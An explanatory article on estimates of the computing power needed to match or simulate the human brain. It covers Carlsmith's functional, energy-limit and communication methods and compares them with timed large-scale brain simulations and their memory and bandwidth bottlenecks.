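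However, their figure of 10²⁵ FLOP/s for metabolites is probably too high, because it assumes that every concentration is updated 10,000 times a second. Much of the chemistry in synapses takes seconds. Updating everything once a second would reduce the figure to 10²¹, or to about 10²³ if one substance in each compartment, such as calcium, were still updated 10,000 times a second. But slow and fast processes affect each other, and the neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that the usual division between them partly reflects what experimenters can measure and what computers can handle.

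### The case for less detail

Several findings suggest that the brain doesn't depend on much of its detail. Synapses, for example, are unreliable. When a spike arrives, the chance that a release site releases any neurotransmitter can be below 10% or above 90%. A program can imitate this by drawing a random number, which takes little computing. One of the experts considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates these probabilities in some elaborate way. If it doesn't, a model gains nothing from calculating each release in molecular detail.

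Noise may also make the exact timing of spikes unimportant. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's activity within half a second. Yet real neurons constantly fire a little early or late without disrupting thought. One explanation is that the brain mostly uses firing rates, meaning the number of spikes over some period. If it does, a program could update neurons less often and ignore single spikes. But some neurons rely on precise timing, such as those barn owls use to locate sounds. People can also recognise an image too quickly for the brain to work out a single neuron's rate, since a cell that fires ten times a second sends only about one spike in a tenth of a second. Averaging over many similar neurons might solve this problem. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the evidence on timing incomplete, so they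 cautiously suggest a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture it. Because ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, even a model that doesn't follow individual channels might need steps that short, and one that does would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter.

The circuit of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythm of the stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters provides good evidence of redundancy. In 2004, researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. A modeller can therefore reproduce the rhythm without finding one exact set of values. Marder, who studies this circuit, points out that its biology also lets it change smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't do. Some of the detail that seems redundant may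 make those changes possible.

Simple models have also predicted the spikes of real neurons quite well. A 2012 review that Carlsmith cites found that simplified point models captured 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 60% to 100% in a type of inhibitory cell. A spike is predictable if the neuron repeats it when the experimenter repeats the stimulus. For cells in the retina, one simple model's spike trains differed from the real ones about as much as the real ones differed from each other on repeated trials.

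The cortical results have a serious weakness because the experimenters usually kept the neurons in a dish and injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, which are the part in dispute. The retinal experiments used light, so they included whatever dendritic processing occurs in the retina, but some important kinds don't occur there. Neuroscientists also know more about the retina than about most of the brain because they can control its input and measure its output. Simple models may succeed there because the retina is simple or just because it is easy to study, and we can't tell which from the published successes.

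The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating each neuron with a Hodgkin-Huxley model would take about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Even 10,000 compartments per neuron, far more than such small cells could need, would take under 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which a single modern graphics processor can deliver. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm now reproduce specific behaviours, but nobody has built one that reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour, and faster computers won't supply the measurements that are still missing.

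## Estimating the brain's computing from its performance and physical limits

Counting neurons and synapses works only if one knows which parts of the brain matter. Three other methods are meant to avoid that question. One compares a piece of the brain with a program that does the same job, another starts from the energy the brain uses, and a third starts from the rate at which it moves information. All three estimate brain-equivalent compute, which doesn't require a program to work the way a brain does. Carlsmith tried each as a check on his count of spikes and synapses.

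### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method estimates the brain's computing power from what a program needs to do the work of one part of it. If a program that needs 10⁹ FLOP/s does everything that a thousandth of the brain does, and the rest of the brain is similar, 10¹² FLOP/s should be enough for all of it. The answer depends heavily on the task. Multiplying two large numbers keeps much of a person's brain busy for some time, but a computer does it in one operation. J. Storrs Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, rates a person doing sums with pencil and paper at about 0.01 operations a second. Vision is a fairer test of the brain's capacity than arithmetic, which brains didn't evolve to do.

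The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells and neurons at the back of the eye. It processes the image before sending it to the brain along the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on one patch of the view, and that the retina looks for edges and motion in each patch. In his experience with robot vision, detecting either takes about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second, because people can't tell separate images apart if they arrive any faster:

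1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 detections a second = 10⁹ calculations a second

He then scaled this up by weight. By his figures, the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this ratio to 100,000 and estimated that the whole brain needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina does several things that Moravec's program would not. It anticipates where a moving object is going, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to the light level, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

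Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. A network that could do this for every possible image would cover all the retina's functions, including undiscovered ones. Carlsmith uses two of these networks. One, from 2017, captured about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. It needs about 10⁵ FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. Running a separate copy for each of the retina's million output cells would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

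The other network, from 2019, predicts the responses of salamander cells. It needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, but nearly all of that is used by a first stage that many cells can share. Carlsmith assumed that 2,500 cells share it, which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and 10¹³ for the whole retina, but he admitted that he had no clear way of choosing that number. In a typical experiment, the network predicts the responses of only 5 to 15 cells. If ten cells shared the first stage, the retina would need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

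These figures are at least 10,000 times Moravec's, and it's hard to say which are more accurate. The networks are incomplete, since they handle only small black-and-white images and don't adapt to changes in light. They may also be larger than necessary, because nobody has shown that a much smaller network couldn't do the job. Predicting every spike is a stricter goal than detecting what the spikes represent. An image-recognition network that processes ten much larger colour pictures a second needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and it probably has to detect edges as part of the task.

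Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds another factor of a thousand to the uncertainty:

| What the scaling compares | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's 10⁹ | Whole brain, from the networks' 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
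| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams, and this difference accounts for most of the range in the table's first row. Moravec preferred to scale from the retina to the brain by mass and volume rather than by number of neurons, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg preferred to count neurons, objecting that the retina and the brain are built differently. But about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of its mass, and there are reports of people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence was only mildly affected. Counting neurons may therefore overstate the cerebellum's importance.

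The retina may not be typical brain tissue. It probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, its cells have fewer connections, and signals pass through it mostly in one direction, while the cortex is full of loops. These differences suggest that the average piece of brain might be harder to replace with a computer. Moravec argued the opposite, that because vision matters so much to survival, evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary tissue. Several retina specialists were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Carlsmith treats the network-based range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s as only weak evidence that his own range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is too low.

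### Scaling up from the visual cortex

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is more like the rest of the brain, but it is hard to find a program that does the same job. Carlsmith's candidate is EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the correct label 95% of the time, about as good as a person on the same test. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

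Networks of this kind have something in common with the cortex. In one study of monkeys, a network trained only to classify pictures explained 51.6% of the explainable activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), where cortical processing of vision begins, compared with 49.8% for a network trained directly on the neural recordings. In another monkey study, experimenters used a network to design images that made neurons in a later visual area fire above their natural rates.

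The estimate then needs two more numbers:

whole brain = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × extra computing for fully human performance ÷ share of the brain doing the task

| | Extra computing | Part of the cortex doing the task | Share of the brain's neurons | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 100 times | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
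| High | 1,000 times | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Both inputs are close to guesses. Carlsmith says he chose the factor of 1,000 arbitrarily. Some allowance is certainly needed, because the networks of 2020 failed in ways people don't. When researchers tested object-recognition programs on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the usual cues, performance fell by 40 to 45%. People can probably also recognise more than 10,000 kinds of object, as well as particular objects such as their own mug.

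The share of the cortex doing the task is even harder to estimate, because V1 does much more than classify pictures. In mice, its activity varies with the animal's movements and with where the animal thinks it is in a virtual maze. In a recording of 307 neurons in monkey V1, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half the neurons. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question that may have no sensible answer.

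The estimate also depends on the task chosen. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and labels several objects in one picture, uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Using it instead would raise the middle estimate to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, unless its task were also assumed to occupy more of the brain. Speech recognition gives a lower estimate. The researcher Eric Drexler estimated that the program Deep Speech 2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s to transcribe speech roughly as well as people do. If that task occupies at least a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain needs no more than 10¹² FLOP/s.

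So the functional method can give almost any answer between 10¹² and 10²⁰, but it still lends some support to the lower figures. The cortex estimate would rise well above 10¹⁷ only if a network that already recognises most everyday objects did less than a thousandth of the work done by a hundredth of V1. That is possible but would be surprising, given how well such networks predict V1's activity.

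### What 20 watts can pay for

Physics also limits how much any machine can compute, though some of the limits are too high to help estimate the brain's computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, with a memory that would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

Landauer's principle gives a much lower figure. It concerns the erasing of a bit, a unit of memory that holds either 0 or 1. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it held before, two possible states become one. The computer's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, therefore falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, in the form of heat. At an absolute temperature T, this takes

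minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Most estimates of the brain's power use lie between 10 and 20 watts, and a watt is a joule per second. Taking the higher figure,

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

Perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes on upkeep rather than signalling, but subtracting that would not even halve the result.

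Converting erased bits into FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because it discards its inputs. If a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, the inputs can't be recovered, because 2 and 6 also add up to 8. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and keeps only one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits. Current multiplication circuits also discard many intermediate results, and erase about 512 bits per multiplication.

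| Assumption | Most FLOP/s that 20 watts could support |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP erases at least one bit | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Each FLOP is an 8-bit operation that erases only its inputs | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Each FLOP takes at least one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Each FLOP is an 8-bit multiplication in a current circuit | 10¹⁹ |

None of these figures is a strict limit on what it takes to match a brain, because a machine can compute without erasing much information. For example, if a machine adds 3 and 5 and keeps the 3 along with the answer, 8, it can recover the 5, so it has lost no information. In theory, reversible operations like this can carry out any computation with a manageable amount of extra time and memory. A brain that used them could do far more than 7 × 10²¹ useful operations a second on 20 watts.

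The limit method therefore assumes that every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or wastes at least as much energy as erasing one would. It also assumes that a single FLOP is enough to replace each operation.

There is good evidence for the first assumption, since brain cells use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit. One molecule of ATP releases about 36 times this minimum, and a spike in the cortex uses over ten billion times the minimum. The brain is also warm and noisy, and it relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. However, the machinery that builds proteins comes within about a factor of ten of Landauer's limit, so evolution can produce very efficient mechanisms. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told Carlsmith that some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible.

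The second assumption is harder to test, because a small amount of information can take a lot of work to produce. RSA-240 is a number about 800 bits long, and its prime factors take up no more space than that, but finding them took about 900 years of processor time. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain does nothing comparable. He thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but he points out that his best reasons concern how much energy neurons waste, and would be nearly as persuasive without Landauer's principle.

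### Comparing the traffic

A processor sits idle if the numbers it needs don't arrive in time, so a well-designed machine balances its arithmetic with its communication. If the brain is well designed too, the amount of information it moves may indicate how much it computes.

AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence for forecasts about AI, measures this in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The unit comes from a test in which a supercomputer searches a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges. AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, so a spike that crosses a synapse is one traversal. This gives the brain between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In the supercomputers it compared, a machine with 10¹² FLOP/s managed about 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS, or one traversal for every 590 FLOP. Applying the same ratio to the brain,

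1.8 × 10¹³ × 590 ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ × 590 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The published range is slightly lower, 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷, apparently because the calculation used a ratio of 1.9 instead of 1.7.

The conversion is hard to justify. It assigns the brain 590 FLOP for every spike that reaches a synapse, only because supercomputers can do that much arithmetic for every edge they traverse. Carlsmith's mechanistic method assigns 1 to 100 FLOP to the same event. AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio, and the comparison included only eight supercomputers. The result is also not independent of the mechanistic method, because both multiply the number of synapses by firing rates. If neurons fire ten times as often as people think, both estimates are too low by the same factor.

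Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a single V100, a graphics processor that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. By his rough estimate, the brain carries 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances and 10¹¹ between nearby neurons. A V100 can exchange 3 × 10¹¹ bytes a second with other chips and 10¹² with its own memory. Since the chip moves more data than the brain, it may also compute at least as much, in which case 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's computing.

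Comparing memory gives a very different answer. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses stores about a byte, holding that data would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The argument assumes that if one part of a machine is well designed, the others are too, and its answers differ by a factor of thousands depending on which part is compared. Carlsmith did not check these estimates in detail and gives them little weight.

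### Carlsmith's answer

After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's performance at tasks. This assumes the right software, which could be very hard to produce. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required.

He also gives odds for a narrower case, a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as the original. His median is again around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with about a 15% chance that less than 10¹³ would be enough. He calls these rough personal judgements about unsettled science, and warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people who expect low numbers.

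The computing power that is enough to do what the brain does may be more than the task needs. If somebody has built a bridge from 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better engineer might use half as many. The brain is the only known machine that does everything a brain does, and nobody knows how close its design is to the best possible one.

The condition about software matters just as much, because training a program can take far more computing than running it. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. A computer could therefore be fast enough to run a program as capable as a person long before anyone had the computing power to train one, or knew how.

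### Why matching a brain is not simulating one

Simulating a computer chip can take far more computing than the chip itself does. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Somebody who didn't understand the chip might simulate it by spending one FLOP on each transistor at each tick, which would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip does. Programmers have simulated the 6502, a much older and simpler processor, transistor by transistor. The simulation ran at a thousandth of the original chip's speed, on a computer with a clock roughly a thousand times faster.

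The same gap appears in estimates for the brain. With its arithmetic corrected, the 2008 roadmap gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for simulating a network of spiking neurons, 10²¹ for electrophysiology and 10²⁵ for metabolites. These are between ten thousand and ten billion times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, but they don't contradict it, because Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to match the brain's performance, not to simulate its workings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil likewise estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for reproducing what brain regions do, with an upper bound of 10¹⁹ for a simulation faithful to one person's personality.

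Landauer's limit doesn't rule out the higher figures either. Simulating the brain's metabolites would take over a thousand times more FLOP/s than an ideal computer running ordinary arithmetic could manage on the brain's 20 watts. The simulation would therefore need more power than the brain, because calculating what molecules do takes far more arithmetic than the molecules can be said to perform.

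There is also no single figure for simulating a brain, because the computing power required depends on how closely the program must resemble one. For example, a program could divide its work between two hemispheres as a brain does, but do everything inside each hemisphere as efficiently as possible. It would perform the right tasks and resemble a brain in one respect, which may or may not be enough to call it a simulation. Carlsmith found no non-arbitrary way to choose the level of resemblance. He also left consciousness and personal identity out of his definition of task performance.

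His figure is even less useful for estimating a body, because where a task needs a body, he counts only the brain's part. There is no obvious way to extend the functional method to a liver, because a liver's job is to make proteins and break down poisons, and a program can only predict how much of each it will do. That prediction may take very little computing. HumMod, a whole-body model with 8,000 variables, needs less than 10⁹ FLOP/s even on a generous count, which is less than Moravec's figure for one retina. This doesn't mean that 10⁹ FLOP/s is enough to simulate a body's cells, and using 10¹⁵ for a detailed simulation of a brain is the same kind of mistake. If computing power grows tenfold every 6.6 years, a forecast based on 10¹⁵ would be about 66 years too early for a brain simulation that had to include metabolites.

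### The published range

AI Impacts found published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. It last updated the collection in 2019 but had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. It says some of the estimates don't look credible.

The lower estimates mostly multiply synapses by firing rates, yet they differ enormously. In 1996 Robert Freitas assumed 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second, which makes 10¹⁴ bits a second. He divided by 64, because a supercomputer handles numbers 64 bits long, and got about 10¹² FLOP/s. Two years later Nick Bostrom assumed ten times as many neurons, five times as many synapses on each and ten times the firing rate. He also allowed five bits for every signal and counted each bit as an operation, which gives about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The biological assumptions account for a factor of 500 between the two estimates,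 and the different ways of counting operations account for another factor of 320.

The higher estimates are generally based on smaller parts of the brain. The philosopher Paul Thagard arrived at 10²¹ calculations a second by counting the brain's proteins as processors. Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate the brain in detail, said in 2018 that following its molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Both his figure and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10⁴³ for single molecules are above the top of AI Impacts' range.

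At the other extreme, Hall's article for the Foresight Institute reports that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought existing computers were already powerful enough. In 2007, a good personal computer could perform about 10¹¹ operations a second. Minsky's view implies that only the software was missing.

More recent work has not settled the question. The two 2026 papers that use 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s take those figures from this literature. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues is about emulation rather than task performance, and it doesn't give a firmer figure.

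## Checking the estimates against brain simulations that have been run

No program simulates a whole brain's chemistry, so the highest estimates can't be checked against a measured running time. Estimates for networks of simple neurons are easier to check, because several teams have run such networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. One team has also timed a smaller network of much more detailed neurons.

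### Twenty years of large runs

Eugene Izhikevich ran the first simulation of a network the size of a human brain in 2005, on 27 ordinary processors. The network had 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, and simulating one second took about seven weeks. His computers couldn't store that many synapses, so the program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reviews later simulations that other groups ran on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. One was a mouse-sized network of 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each. A later network, the size of a cat's cortex, ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second that its neurons averaged, so an average of two would make it 1,286 times slower. The review lists 0.887 trillion synapses for this network, but the original paper's title gives 10¹³ (10 trillion), so 8.87 trillion is more likely.

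Later simulations of human-sized networks used much bigger machines. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, reports running a network of 45 billion neurons on its supercomputer Fugaku. In 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on more than 14,000 graphics processors. *CerebroSim*, from September 2026, describes a run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, with the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses.

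The most detailed of the large simulations covers only a mouse's cortex. GeekWire reported in November 2025 that each simulated neuron has hundreds of compartments, and that the Fugaku supercomputer took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ | simple spiking | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
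| Cat-sized cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion (corrected) | simple spiking | Blue Gene, 147,456 processors | 643 per spike per second |
| RIKEN, 2022 | 45 billion | 35 trillion | spiking | Fugaku | – |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | simple spiking | 14,012 graphics processors | – |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 |
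| *CerebroSim*, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – |

The dashes mark runs without a slowdown factor, which show only that a model of that size fits on the machine. The LineShine team, led by Guangnan Feng and Yutong Lu, reports that the main computation took about 2,900 seconds in one series of tests, but doesn't say how many seconds of brain activity this covered. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) call the running times of Lu's group impressive but give no figure.

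Nobody seems to have published a human-sized brain simulation run on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (one that can do 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), yet. The clearest sign of preparation is that the acknowledgments of *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) mention access to JEDI, JUPITER's smaller development system, for work on the brain simulator NEST.

### Working backwards from two runs

As with the heart and the arteries, we can estimate the computing speed needed for real time by multiplying the machine's speed by the slowdown factor, assuming the program would use a faster machine as efficiently.

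Izhikevich's processors ran at 3 gigahertz. If each could do two operations per tick, all 27 together had a peak of about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, so the implied requirement is

1.6 × 10¹¹ × 4.2 million ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The estimate for this type of model was 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if every synapse is updated each millisecond, and about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ if synapses are updated only when spikes arrive, once a second on average. Izhikevich's processors couldn't have done the larger amount of arithmetic in seven weeks, so his program must have skipped most of the idle synapses or done less arithmetic for each one. The run implies a figure about 60 times the smaller estimate, partly because regenerating the connections took extra arithmetic. The processors also probably spent much of their time waiting for memory, and his neurons may have fired more than once a second.

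The mouse-cortex run has better data, because *CerebroSim* cites an estimate of the speed the program achieved, 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as well as the number of nodes. GeekWire puts Fugaku's speed at 4.42 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the estimate and the slowdown factor come from the same run, there are two implied requirements:

from the machine's rated speed: 4.42 × 10¹⁷ × 32 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

from the speed achieved: 7.31 × 10¹⁵ × 32 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

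The theoretical count assumes that each neuron has 300 compartments and that each compartment needs as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, 1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s. At that rate, 9 million neurons would need 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 4,400 times less than the figure based on rated speed. A factor of 60 arises because the machine achieved under 2% of its rated speed. The remaining factor of about 70 arises because the program did more arithmetic than the count assumes.

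That second factor is harder to explain. Neulite's *Publication*, a page from the simulator's makers, calls the neurons "perisomatic", which normally means that only the membrane near the cell body has voltage-dependent channels. The dendrites should then need less arithmetic than the count assumes. But the cell bodies probably have more kinds of channel than the two in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and the program may use a time step shorter than 0.1 milliseconds. It also has to solve for the voltages of neighbouring compartments together. The count includes none of this, so on its own it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

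Scaling up the achieved speed by the number of neurons gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a human brain, close to the corrected figure of 10²¹ for electrophysiology in the 2008 roadmap. The agreement is partly luck, because the roadmap assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron and the mouse model has hundreds. Scaling up the rated speed in the same way gives 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s.

The higher figure is more relevant to a forecast because hardware trends usually track rated or peak speed, and the requirement has to be in the same terms. If speed grows tenfold every 6.6 years, using the achieved speed instead would make the date about 12 years too early.

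### Waiting for data

The heart simulation Cardioid ran at about 60% of its machine's peak speed. *CerebroSim* sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of its nodes' combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The brain programs reach a smaller share of peak speed mainly because they do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory.

A LineShine node can do 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but its fastest memory delivers only about 8 × 10¹² bytes a second. To run at peak speed, the node must do 15 operations for every byte it receives. The cat-sized simulation had 144 terabytes of memory for 8.87 trillion synapses, or about 16 bytes per synapse to store data such as its weight and the neuron it leads to. If delivering a spike takes 1 to 10 FLOP and the program must first fetch 16 bytes, the node can run at only 0.4% to 4% of its peak speed. The 1% that Feng's team measured falls within that range, although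 their program also does other work.

The order in which the program uses the data makes this worse. A heart cell exchanges current with its neighbours, whose data can be stored nearby, but a neuron may send spikes to thousands of others whose data is scattered across the machine's memory, and which neurons will fire isn't known in advance. Two spikes can also reach the same neuron at once, so two parts of the program try to change the same number. Many programs prevent this by making one part wait. Feng's team instead assigns each receiving neuron to a single part of the program.

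Spikes that travel between nodes cause a separate problem because they are sent in small messages. In the LineShine run, each process (a running copy of the program) sent messages to about 19,000 others on average, and a typical message held 357 bytes. The network is efficient only with messages of several thousand bytes. Sending these one at a time would use only about 4% of its capacity, so the program bundles messages that are going the same way.

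The program also takes advantage of the time spikes take to travel along an axon, which averages about 76 time steps in this model. It can send a spike early and continue calculating while the message is on its way. Compared with standard communication software, these methods made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster.

Adding processors eventually brings smaller gains in speed. When the team simulated half a brain and doubled the number of nodes from 9,216 to 18,432, the program ran only about 1.5 times faster, because the nodes no longer had enough calculation to do while data passed between them.

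Memory capacity is another limit, and Feng's team partly avoids it with an idea Izhikevich used in 2005. The program can regenerate a synapse from a starting number, using a formula that always gives the same result. In tests on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Regeneration works because the model's synapses start out random and never change. A copy of a particular person would have synapses shaped by that person's experience, which no short formula could regenerate, and a simulation of any brain that learns would have to store the changes.

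### Why FLOP/s may be the wrong unit

LineShine's 22,680 nodes have a combined peak of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly 250 times what 10¹⁵ synapses need if the program updates them only when spikes arrive. But storing those synapses at 16 bytes each takes 16 petabytes, and the whole machine has about 13 petabytes of memory. Forecasters who considered only arithmetic would therefore conclude that the hardware arrived long ago, even though LineShine's memory is still slightly too small.

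There is a similar mismatch in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with point or five-compartment neurons needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent NVIDIA graphics processor, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes. Just holding the model would take four to seven of these processors, which would then have to exchange spikes.

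A processor with a higher peak speed can even run a simulation more slowly. *Constructive community race* (2025) compares simulators by how fast they run the same model of a small piece of cortex. In one of the studies it covers, the model ran faster on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a card made for computer games, than on a Tesla V100, a data-centre processor with a higher peak speed. Speed depends on software as well as hardware. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that a program from Lu's group running on graphics processors was about ten times as fast as NEST on ordinary processors, though the two programs simulated slightly different networks.

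Computers' arithmetic speed has been growing faster than the speed at which they move data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years arithmetic speed grows by a factor of 3.0, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can fetch data) by 1.6, and the speed of interconnects (the links between processors) by 1.4.

| | Growth every two years | Growth in ten years | Tenfold time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
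|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.0 times | 243 times | 4.2 years | 13 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 10 times | 9.8 years | 29 years |
| Interconnects | 1.4 times | 5 times | 13.7 years | 41 years |

If a simulation is a thousand times too slow because of arithmetic, it would reach real time in 13 years at these rates. If the links between processors are the cause, it would take 41 years. The rates also imply that a program limited by memory will use a shrinking share of each new machine's peak speed, so the peak FLOP/s it needs will rise even if the model stays the same.

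A more useful requirement would list the arithmetic per second, the memory to hold the model, the bandwidth to read it, and the longest delay the program can tolerate between processors. A model with 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive one spike a second would need roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 16 petabytes of memory, and 16 petabytes a second of bandwidth.

Wang and Aimone expect that adding dendrites and learning could eventually make neurons, rather than synapses, use most of the computing resources. A program that does a lot of arithmetic inside each neuron spends less of its time waiting for spikes, so FLOP/s may be a better guide for very detailed models than for simple ones. Even so, the mouse-cortex program, which used hundreds of compartments per neuron, achieved less than 2% of Fugaku's rated speed. Wang and Aimone also suggest neuromorphic chips, whose design is based on the brain. Many of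 these chips store synapses next to the circuits that use them, so a trend in ordinary processors might not apply to them.

### What a completed run shows

A timed run measures how much computing one model took with one program on one machine. The same model can later need less computing, as happened when Feng's team improved its communication software. It can also need more if it turns out to lack something important.

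Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the mouse-cortex simulation, told GeekWire that building one "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The simulation combines 86 brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025). But its synapses never change, it has no neuromodulators, and it receives only crude sensory input. Arkhipov also thinks a whole monkey brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku, but if computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, that simulation would run about 21,000 times slower than real time.

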